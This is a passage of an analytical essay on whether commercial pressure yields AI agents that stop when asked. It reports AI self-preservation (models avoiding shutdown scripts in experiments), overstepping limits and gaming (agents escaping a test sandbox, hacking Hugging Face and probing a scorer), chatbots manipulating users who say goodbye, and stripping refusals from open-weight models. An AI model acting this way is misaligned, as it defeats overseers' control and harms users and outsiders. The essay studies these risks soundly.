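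Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent that has learned to score well in training and then faces a situation unlike any it trained on, where it can shut down or carry on. Many different goals would have produced the same good behaviour in training, but how the agent values the new outcomes depends on which of those goals it learned.

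Their proof works by swapping the values of two outcomes. Suppose that under one possible goal, shutting down is worth 10, once, while another state that the agent can keep returning to is worth 0.5 a visit. If repeated visits count for ten times as much as a single one, they add up to 5, and the agent shuts down. If the two values are swapped, shutting down is worth 0.5 and the repeated visits add up to 100, so the agent carries on. Every goal that favours shutdown has a counterpart like this that favours carrying on, and if there are nine states the agent can keep returning to, it has nine counterparts. If all goals that fit the training are equally likely, the chance that the agent shuts down is therefore at most one in ten.

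### Reasons to expect that it will

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes both results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). He argues that Krakovna and Kramar reach their conclusion by assuming that all goals consistent with training are equally likely. On that assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would have learned nothing about whether to steal an albino one. Models instead learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases fairly reliably. By the same reasoning, a model that has stopped for engineers thousands of times would probably stop for one in an unfamiliar setting.

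This is the best argument for the fourth premise, because it explains how customers could get a quality they cannot observe. It works well for new situations that resemble old ones, as an albino snake resembles a garden snake. It is less clear whether an order to abandon a half-finished database migration resembles an order to accept retraining that would change the model's goals. Thorstad accepts that generalisation is imperfect and that developers might need to include more shutdown requests in training.

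Thorstad replies to Thornley that a request can change what an agent prefers. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an agent may prefer in the abstract to stay on, but prefer to shut down once a person has asked it to. The request is evidence that carrying on could go badly. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also see a difference between blocking the shutdown button after a request and leaving it alone, even if everything else turns out the same, whereas Thornley's proof assumes that it sees no difference.

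The reply shows that the theorems do not settle how real agents will behave. But Thorstad's model begins when the request to stop arrives, and the agent in the hard case described earlier acts before then, hiding a missing field so that nobody asks it to stop. An agent that cared about the engineer's wishes would presumably report the missing field as well as stop when asked. The argument then depends on training having produced that care and not just a habit of stopping on command, which is what the fourth premise needs to establish.

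Thorstad also asks a narrower question than the one about markets. He asks whether existing arguments show that it is hard to build agents that would shut down when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, and concludes that these arguments need further assumptions and evidence. That leaves open how likely agents are to resist shutdown, in a catastrophe or in a high-stakes business setting.

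#### Evidence from experiments

Clearer instructions removed most of the models' resistance to shutdown in one experiment. As Thorstad recounts it, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown 88–95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, GPT-5 never avoided it, o3 did so 2% of the time and Grok 4 did so 72% of the time. An instruction to put shutdown above everything else brought Grok 4's rate down to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to shut down, or why.

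Thorstad concludes that the experiment is not strong evidence that models resist when the request and the reasons for it are both clear, and that people should make both clear. If clarity is enough, a buyer can fix much of the problem with a sentence or two in the agent's instructions. However, the models in the experiment had little at stake and date from 2025 or earlier.

*ShutdownMod* provides some evidence that stopping when asked generalises within office work. Gemini, Grok, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 rarely ignored requests to stop in any of the three collections, so whatever had taught them to stop was not specific to one type of task. But Qwen ignored 0.9% of requests on SWE-bench and 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, so a buyer who tested it only on SWE-bench would have badly misjudged how it behaved on Terminal-Bench. Good behaviour in simulated coding work also did not carry over to AISI's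 cybersecurity tests, where GPT-6 Astra went out of scope more often than its predecessor.

So behaviour on one ordinary task often generalises to others, but not reliably. Whether it generalises from ordinary tasks to high-stakes resistance is largely untested, and in the few tests that exist, the models may have recognised that they were being tested.

### Training agents not to resist

If developers can train directly against resistance to shutdown, they do not have to hope that compliance with everyday stops will generalise. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tries to do this by training agents to do well in the time they have, but to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. Such an agent would have no reason to give anything up to run longer. Thornley co-wrote both this paper and *ShutdownMod*, so overlapping groups of researchers produce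 much of the work on this problem.

The training method rewards variety. The agent plays the same small game many times, and in each round it can accept the normal shutdown time or press a button that delays it. For collecting a coin worth *c*, it earns

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

where λ is a number below 1, *i* is the number of the round, *a* is how often the agent has already chosen a run of this length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most it could collect in a run of this length. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long run in round one will have its reward multiplied by about 0.95 if it chooses the long run again in round two, and by about 1.05 if it switches. Because the agent cannot remember its earlier choices, it cannot simply alternate, and the best strategy is to choose between the lengths at random and then collect as much as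 possible.

Cullen and colleagues trained agents on 976 small grids and tested them on 200 new ones. On a neutrality score that reaches 1 when an agent splits evenly between two lengths, agents trained with two standard learning methods scored 0.75 and 0.77. They collected about three-quarters of the coins available for the length they had chosen, 11% and 18% more than agents with conventional training. A language model that chose between written descriptions of the same actions scored 0.96 on neutrality and made the best choice for each length.

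A later summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a test closer to real resistance, in which language models could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred. Training cut the average probability that they would do so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which interference was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less. This is some of the first evidence that training against resistance can carry over to a new setting, but the trained models still interfered about a quarter of the time, so they are far from safe to rely on.

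#### Whether buyers would pay for it

Thorstad objects that this training makes agents worse at their jobs. In the simplest grids, the agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press a button to lengthen the run and collect one worth 4. A conventional agent always presses and gets 4, while a neutral agent presses half the time and averages 3. If the second coin were worth 100, the conventional agent would get 100 and the neutral agent would average 51. Cullen and colleagues count both agents as fully useful because they measure performance against what was possible in the run length the agent chose, but a buyer who wanted the coins would find the neutral agent less useful.

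Cullen and colleagues argue that the grids exaggerate the loss. In the wider world, they expect an agent trained in this way to act as if it could not affect its chance of shutdown at any moment, and otherwise to plan sensibly, as a person might if they were certain that nothing could change their risk of death. The retailer's agent would then work through the whole migration but spend no effort on keeping itself switched on. Most businesses would lose little from this. But the argument relies on a proof with further conditions, and the experiments so far have covered only small grids and short written choices.

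A buyer will notice any loss in the first week but may never notice the benefit, because it is a credence quality. Even a small loss could therefore put a developer at a disadvantage against a rival that skipped the training, unless something other than customers' experience, such as a regulator's rule or the developer's own convictions, offset it.

Nayebi's design for a provably corrigible agent faces the same difficulty more acutely. Its highest-priority score rewards the agent for waiting for a person's decision and penalises it for acting without one, so the agent's best policy in the one-step version of his model is to wait whenever it can. Customers who have turned off approval requests because they found them tiresome are unlikely to pay extra for an agent that always asks. Nayebi considers the remaining problem to be the ordinary machine-learning one of finding data that cover enough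 situations and generalising from them. Commercial use gives developers plenty of data about everyday stops but almost none about the stops an agent would have most reason to resist.

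## Deployment settings in which the argument fails

The retailer with the database migration is an easy case for the market argument. It pays for the agent, employs the engineer who might need to stop it, and loses its own records if nobody does. The argument's fifth premise is that the settings that matter most have buyers and liability like this, but several important settings do not.

### Four conditions for commercial pressure

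Customers pay for an agent that stops only if they sometimes want it to stop, and what they buy protects only the people whose orders it follows. Lost sales and lawsuits influence a developer only if the losses reach the buyer or the seller. And nobody can give an order, complain or sue before noticing that something is wrong. The argument therefore needs a setting to meet four conditions:

1. The buyer wants the agent to stop when there is good reason to stop it.
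2. The person who needs to stop it is the buyer, or can bind the buyer, for instance through a contract.
3. The buyer or the seller bears the harm if the agent doesn't stop.
4. Someone can see the overreach in time to act on it.

A setting may meet several conditions only partly, and the shortfalls multiply. In the cost model, a buyer and seller who bear 80% of the losses save $16 per task by choosing the deferential agent, which costs them $5 in delays. But if they trace only a quarter of the overreaches to the agent, they notice just $4 of that saving, which is less than the cost of the delays, so they choose the ordinary agent. If a setting fails one condition completely, the others can't make up for it. A buyer who would bear all the harm still has no reason to pay for a stop button if the order to stop would always arrive too late.

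### Ordinary office and coding work

Office and coding work comes closest to meeting all four conditions. The engineer wants the agent to stop when she tells it to, and the retailer has authorised her to stop it. When the agent wiped the customer database in the earlier example, the retailer and the seller bore $399,000 of the $500,000 loss, and an insurer bore the rest. Their combined share of about 80% is well above the 25% at which deference starts to pay.

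Noticing the overreach in time is harder. The agent at PocketOS deleted a live database in nine seconds, and an agent that reads a payroll file it should not open leaves no damage to notice. For destructive actions, the software around the model can often give people time to respond. If the host kept deleted data for a week, the engineer could recover the records however fast the agent had acted. This costs little, but it works only for reversible actions and doesn't help when an agent reads a file it shouldn't.

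Even here, some of the harm falls on outsiders, as it did on PocketOS's customers. Coding agents also write software that strangers will use, and a security flaw may hurt them long after the buyer has accepted the work.

### Developers' own agents

AI developers use agents to write code, run experiments and test new models, and these agents have no outside customer. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It meant the agents to work in isolation from the internet and from one another, but Perez recounts that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, organised a message board and reached the internet, and that some 700 compromised Hugging Face's systems. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with reduced safeguards,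 and the one mainly responsible was a highly capable research model that the company used only internally.

According to Hugging Face's technical account, as reported by Fortune (2026), the agents searched the platform's data for answers to a benchmark called ExploitGym. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later concluded that the attack was mainly aimed at working out how the automated scorer operated, not at stealing answers. On either account, the agents overreached to get a better result on their task, as one would expect if training had rewarded results alone. The two groups' review can show little about how the behaviour developed, because OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report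 on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

OpenAI wanted its agents to stay in the test environment, but when they broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face was the company that needed to stop them. It had no authority over the agents and did not know whose they were, so even a perfect off-switch at OpenAI would have been of little use to it. Hugging Face's security team, helped by its own agents, detected the intrusion and cut it off. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models four days later.

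OpenAI also failed to notice the problem in time. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their tests. A customer whose rented agents did this might have complained or left, but at OpenAI any complaint would have had to come from employees of the company that wanted the research done.

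OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) maintains that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, OpenAI protected the work its customers see better than some of its riskiest research. The market argument would predict good protection for products, but here the market's effect did not extend to that research. OpenAI made this claim in hindsight, however, and some of the difference was presumably deliberate, since researchers can't measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to attack.

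Hugging Face had to detect, stop and investigate an attack that came from tests it had no part in. OpenAI bore some of the losses too, since it paid for outside help, including the security company CrowdStrike, and suffered the bad publicity, investigations and interrupted training described earlier. But the two companies had not agreed beforehand how to divide the losses, as a buyer and seller can.

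The best reply is that a developer is its agents' most demanding user, because an agent that games its test spoils the result and one that damages research infrastructure delays the next model. After the break-in, OpenAI planned to tighten network protection and monitor more closely. It also planned changes to reinforcement learning and to pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from large amounts of text. The developer therefore had reason to change training without any customer's involvement. But it made these plans only after an outsider had been harmed, and a developer in a race still has to weigh its own safety against speed.

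A law could apply that pressure earlier. The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill that Semafor links to the attack, could cover internal agents, because a duty to be able to shut models down need not depend on a sale. It would still have helped little during the four days when OpenAI had not traced the attack. This gap matters even though internal agents are few, because developers run their newest models internally before they sell them.

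### Websites that ask an agent to leave

In Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, the party that wanted an agent to stop was neither its developer nor its user. Perplexity is an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon requires agents to identify themselves in its store and claims the right to turn them away. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, alleges that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Perplexity agreed to stop, but in 2025 it returned with an agent that logged in to customers' own accounts and passed itself off as an ordinary Chrome browser. In August Amazon asked for the agent to identify itself, Perplexity refused, and Amazon put up a technical barrier. According to the letter, Perplexity released a version that got round the barrier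 within 24 hours.

Perplexity rejects the accusations and calls the lawsuit a "bald attempt" to keep out agents because they don't look at advertisements, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part.

Amazon would object to Perplexity's assistant even if it stopped the moment a user told it to, bought only what she had asked for, and checked with her before paying. The assistant's deference to its user is part of the problem, because she wants it to carry on. Amazon also addressed its requests to Perplexity rather than to the software, and the alleged choice to disguise the agent was the company's, so the case provides little evidence about the model's disposition.

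#### What the courts have decided

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' Amazon accounts, but on 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the court's reasoning that, in law, the user accesses Amazon, because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes a passage in which the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

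The ruling was preliminary and concerned hacking laws, and the judges left contract and tort claims open. In September they refused to reconsider the result (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that a judge had narrowed the amended suit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

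None of this gives Perplexity a reason to train an agent that leaves when a website asks. The August ruling rewards connecting through the user's own computer. Cooley notes that a company could become responsible for the access if it exercised more control over its agent. A developer that controlled its agents more closely, and could stop them more easily, might therefore take on more legal risk.

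#### How an outsider can bind the buyer

The best reply is that an outsider who objects to an agent can give its buyer a reason to care. The appeals court noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. In September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from its agent, Muse, Amazon applied those terms to Muse's users. They began to see a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had accepted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Someone who relies on her Amazon account now has a reason to prefer an agent that Amazon accepts, just as a bank's customer has a reason to prefer one that the bank allows.

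The argument works for a company with millions of customers and a technical staff, but not for a small bookseller whose site an agent visits 10,000 times a night without logging in, or for a person who keeps receiving an agent's sales emails. They have no contract with the agent's buyer and nothing to withhold from the buyer. If they can't block the agent, they have to persuade the buyer or go to court.

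It is also unclear whether an agent should obey every outsider who tells it to leave. A shop might exclude agents because they make it easy to compare prices. The Ninth Circuit thought an injunction would "impair consumer choice", and the digital-rights group EFF, which had supported Perplexity's reading of the hacking law, welcomed the decision. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, worries that if websites can keep agents out by contract, ordinary people may break rules they never knew about. But he also sees why the law might support a website that has clearly stated its wishes. The market can't settle who is entitled to stop an agent, because buyers pay only for agents that obey the people they choose.

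### Companion apps that answer a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship, romance or support through conversation. Their chatbots are barely agents, since they do little besides talk, but a user who says goodbye is asking the chatbot to stop. Many of these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, all of which can grow when people stay longer, and advertisers who pay for users' attention have no reason to want conversations to end.

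De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that users said goodbye to chatbots in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three collections, and in more than half of the most involved conversations. They then tested six of the most downloaded companion apps. The language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the chatbot before saying goodbye. The chatbots answered 37% of 1,200 farewells with one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies appealed to guilt ("You're leaving already?"), some hinted at something the user was about to miss, and some described holding the user back.

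The researchers tested these tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative replies increased people's activity in the chat after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger at the reply, not enjoyment.

The user can always close the app, but the chatbot influences whether she does. Soares and colleagues wanted to rule out this behaviour in a corrigible agent, and here a company can profit from it. The study doesn't establish that the companies designed the tactics. A model could also have picked them up from the human conversations it was trained on, or from training that rewarded longer chats. Four exchanges with a simulated user also don't show how an app responds to someone who has used it for a year.

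But the tactics also annoy customers. In the final experiment, they made people more likely to say that they would abandon the app, speak badly of it and consider the company legally liable. Whether this would deter the company depends partly on how many more customers actually leave. Suppose a subscriber pays $10 a month and 5% of subscribers leave each month, so that the average one stays for 20 months and brings in $200. Suppose also that manipulative goodbyes earn the company another $1 a month from each subscriber. If they raise the monthly loss of subscribers to 6%, the average one brings in only $183 and the tactic loses money. If they raise it to 5.2%, the average one brings in about $212 and the tactic makes money. It breaks even at 5.5%.

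A company will see the same evening how many extra minutes users stay after a manipulative reply to their goodbye, but it may need months to detect half a percentage point of lost subscribers. Needy or coercive wording provoked the strongest reaction in the experiment, so a company that wants to keep both the minutes and the subscribers has a reason to appeal to curiosity instead of guilt. Customers' resentment would then make the manipulation subtler without ending it. Lawmakers can act where customers don't notice, but their rules have so far covered other things. California's SB 243, for example, requires companion apps to remind minors every three hours to take a break, but doesn't regulate how the apps reply to a goodbye.

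### Work where a pause loses the contest

Some buyers can lose money or a battle when their agent hesitates. In the cost model, the deferential agent's pauses cost $5 a task. Suppose that in one task out of 100, a pause also lets a rival take a deal worth $10,000. The average cost of pausing rises to $105 a task, more than five times the $20 that deference saves, so the buyer will choose an agent that doesn't ask. The buyer may still want an agent that stops when told, but this ability helps only if someone can give the order in time.

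#### Trading

On 1 August 2012 faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. It was a conventional program, not an AI agent, but it raised the same problem of control. Knight's staff wanted to stop the software, had the authority to do so and worked for the company that was losing the money. But they could not work out what was wrong, and one attempted repair made matters worse. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Even a trading firm with a strong incentive to stop its software may therefore not have time to do so.

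Regulation can limit the damage from an agent that trades wildly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight Capital $12 million for breaking an existing rule that required brokers to limit the risks of the orders they sent to market. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. Such rules can survive competition because they bind every rival and don't slow ordinary trades. But they are external controls, so they give the agent's developer no reason to train the model differently and don't make the agent ask before a risky trade.

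#### Cyber defence

Defenders also need to act quickly. Hugging Face's own agents helped to halt the intrusion in July, and a company under attack would be unlikely to want its defences to wait for a security manager who is asleep. But a defensive agent that mistakes heavy evening traffic for an attack might cut off the company's payment system. The company would bear much of that loss, so it has good reason to want to be able to overrule the agent.

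In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Security companies send out such updates quickly because new attacks spread quickly. After the outage, CrowdStrike staged its releases more carefully and gave customers more control over when they received them. This supports the market argument, since a seller gave up some speed after its customers were harmed. But the outage also harmed people who were not CrowdStrike's customers, such as airline passengers who missed their flights. A sensible compromise for agents is to approve reversible steps in advance, such as isolating one laptop, and to require a person's consent for anything larger, so that the buyer gives up speed only where a mistake would do serious damage.

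#### Weapons that lose their link

Operators control most military drones by radio, and the enemy tries to jam the signal. A drone that turns back whenever it loses contact is easy to defeat, so armies have a reason to buy drones that carry on. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used drones that can keep following an operator's chosen target after jamming cuts the link. If an ambulance then pulls up beside the target, the operator may not see it and can't call off the attack. The people in the ambulance bear the harm but have no practical claim against the army or the manufacturer.

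The best reply is that armed forces care about reliable command more than almost any other customer. A commander can't plan around weapons that might attack unplanned targets. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 bars a semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact from attacking targets that no operator has selected. More generally, it requires a weapon that can't complete its attack within the intended time and area to break off or get further input from the operator. Both sides in Ukraine have flown drones controlled through a long fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed. They accept the added weight and limited range to keep the operator in control.

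Military demand therefore favours weapons that stay in scope and, where possible, a working link to them. But the rule on lost contact allows a weapon to finish an attack on a target that a person has already chosen. Somebody would have to cancel that attack to protect the ambulance, and neither the army's preference nor the directive guarantees that anyone can.

### Agents with no seller behind them

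Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on their own computer. The developer may earn nothing from the copy, can't see what it does and can't update or withdraw it after finding a fault. A dissatisfied user has no subscription to cancel. Liability is also weaker, partly because the EU exempts non-commercial open-source software.

Users can remove restrictions that a developer trained into an open-weight model. In 2024, researchers led by Andy Arditi studied 13 open-weight chat models and found that their refusals of harmful requests depended largely on one pattern of activity inside each model. Suppressing that pattern removed most of the refusals and left the models' other abilities almost intact. The study covered refusals, not stopping when asked, and few people would want to own an agent that ignores them. But users who find approval requests tiresome might well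 remove an agent's habit of asking, however carefully the developer trained it.

The market argument still largely holds for much self-hosted work, even though no company sells the agent. Someone like Summer Yue, who lost her own emails to OpenClaw, has a strong reason to look for a more obedient agent. The argument is weaker when a self-hosted agent harms somebody else. The victim may be able to seek compensation only from an uninsured individual, and no company will hold the records that would show what happened.

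*ShutdownMod* hints that weaker commercial pressure may already show in models' behaviour. The three models that ignored stop requests in real developers' sessions, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, come from companies known for publishing their models' weights. The four models that ignored none come from companies that sell access to their leading models without publishing the weights. Seven models are too few to rule out other explanations, such as a difference in general ability.

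Developers of open-weight models do have reasons to care whether their models stop when asked and stay in scope. Many also sell access to the same models through their own services, so the free copies share the behaviour they train for paying customers. Businesses often rent open-weight models from a cloud provider, which they can complain to or leave. Reputation matters even when users pay nothing, as OpenClaw's quick repair of its stop command suggests. A person who runs an agent at home can also switch off the computer, though she may not reach it in time to prevent harm.

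### Criminal users

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and then threatened to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Claude Code helped with much of the work, from breaking into networks to drafting the demands.

A criminal has good reason to buy an agent that stops when he tells it to and does nothing beyond his instructions, because an agent that attracts attention could get him arrested. But his victims are the people who need the agent to stop, and he gains from their loss, so he would not choose an agent that stops for them, whatever its price. They need an agent that refuses the task or defers to its developer over its user.

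The best reply is that a company that hosts its model is entitled to stop it, whatever the user says, and has strong reasons to do so. Its other customers don't want to share a supplier with extortionists, and governments may intervene if it does nothing. Anthropic closed the criminal's accounts and built a new classifier to detect similar activity. This pressure from legitimate buyers and the state works against the criminal buyer's wishes, but it depends on someone noticing the abuse, and in this case at least 17 organisations had already become victims. A criminal who loses his account can also turn to an open-weight model, where no developer can cut him off. He may get a less capable agent, but he escapes nearly every pressure on which the market argument relies.

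### The settings compared

Each rating below is a judgement about a serious incident of the kind described for that setting. The ratings concern the pressure for an agent to stop or stay in scope. Even a "yes" in every column would not show that this pressure produces corrigibility, because buyers can't observe the rare stops an agent would have most reason to resist. Settings can overlap, as when a criminal runs an open-weight model, and a case like that has the weaknesses of both settings.

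| Setting | Does the buyer want the agent to stop? | Is the person who needs the stop the buyer, or able to bind the buyer? | Does the buyer or seller bear the harm? | Can someone see the overreach in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office and coding work | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Sometimes |
| Developers' internal agents | Yes, though there is no outside buyer | No, when an outsider is the victim | Partly | No, in the Hugging Face case |
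| Websites that ask an agent to leave | No | Only if they can enforce their terms | Little of it | Often, unless the agent hides |
| Companion apps | The user does, but an advertiser does not | Yes, if the user pays | Only through lost customers | Often not, if the tactic is subtle |
| Trading | Yes, but not to pause | Yes, within the firm | Mostly, unless the wider market suffers | Often too late |
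| Cyber defence | Yes, but not to pause | Yes, within the company | Mostly, apart from its customers' losses | Sometimes |
| Weapons that lose their link | Not if jamming could trigger the stop | No, for bystanders | No, for bystanders | No |
| Open-weight and self-hosted agents | Usually | Yes for the user, no for outsiders | The user's own losses only | Only if the user is watching |
| Criminal users | Only on their own orders | No, except a host that can cut them off | No | Sometimes, if a developer hosts the model |
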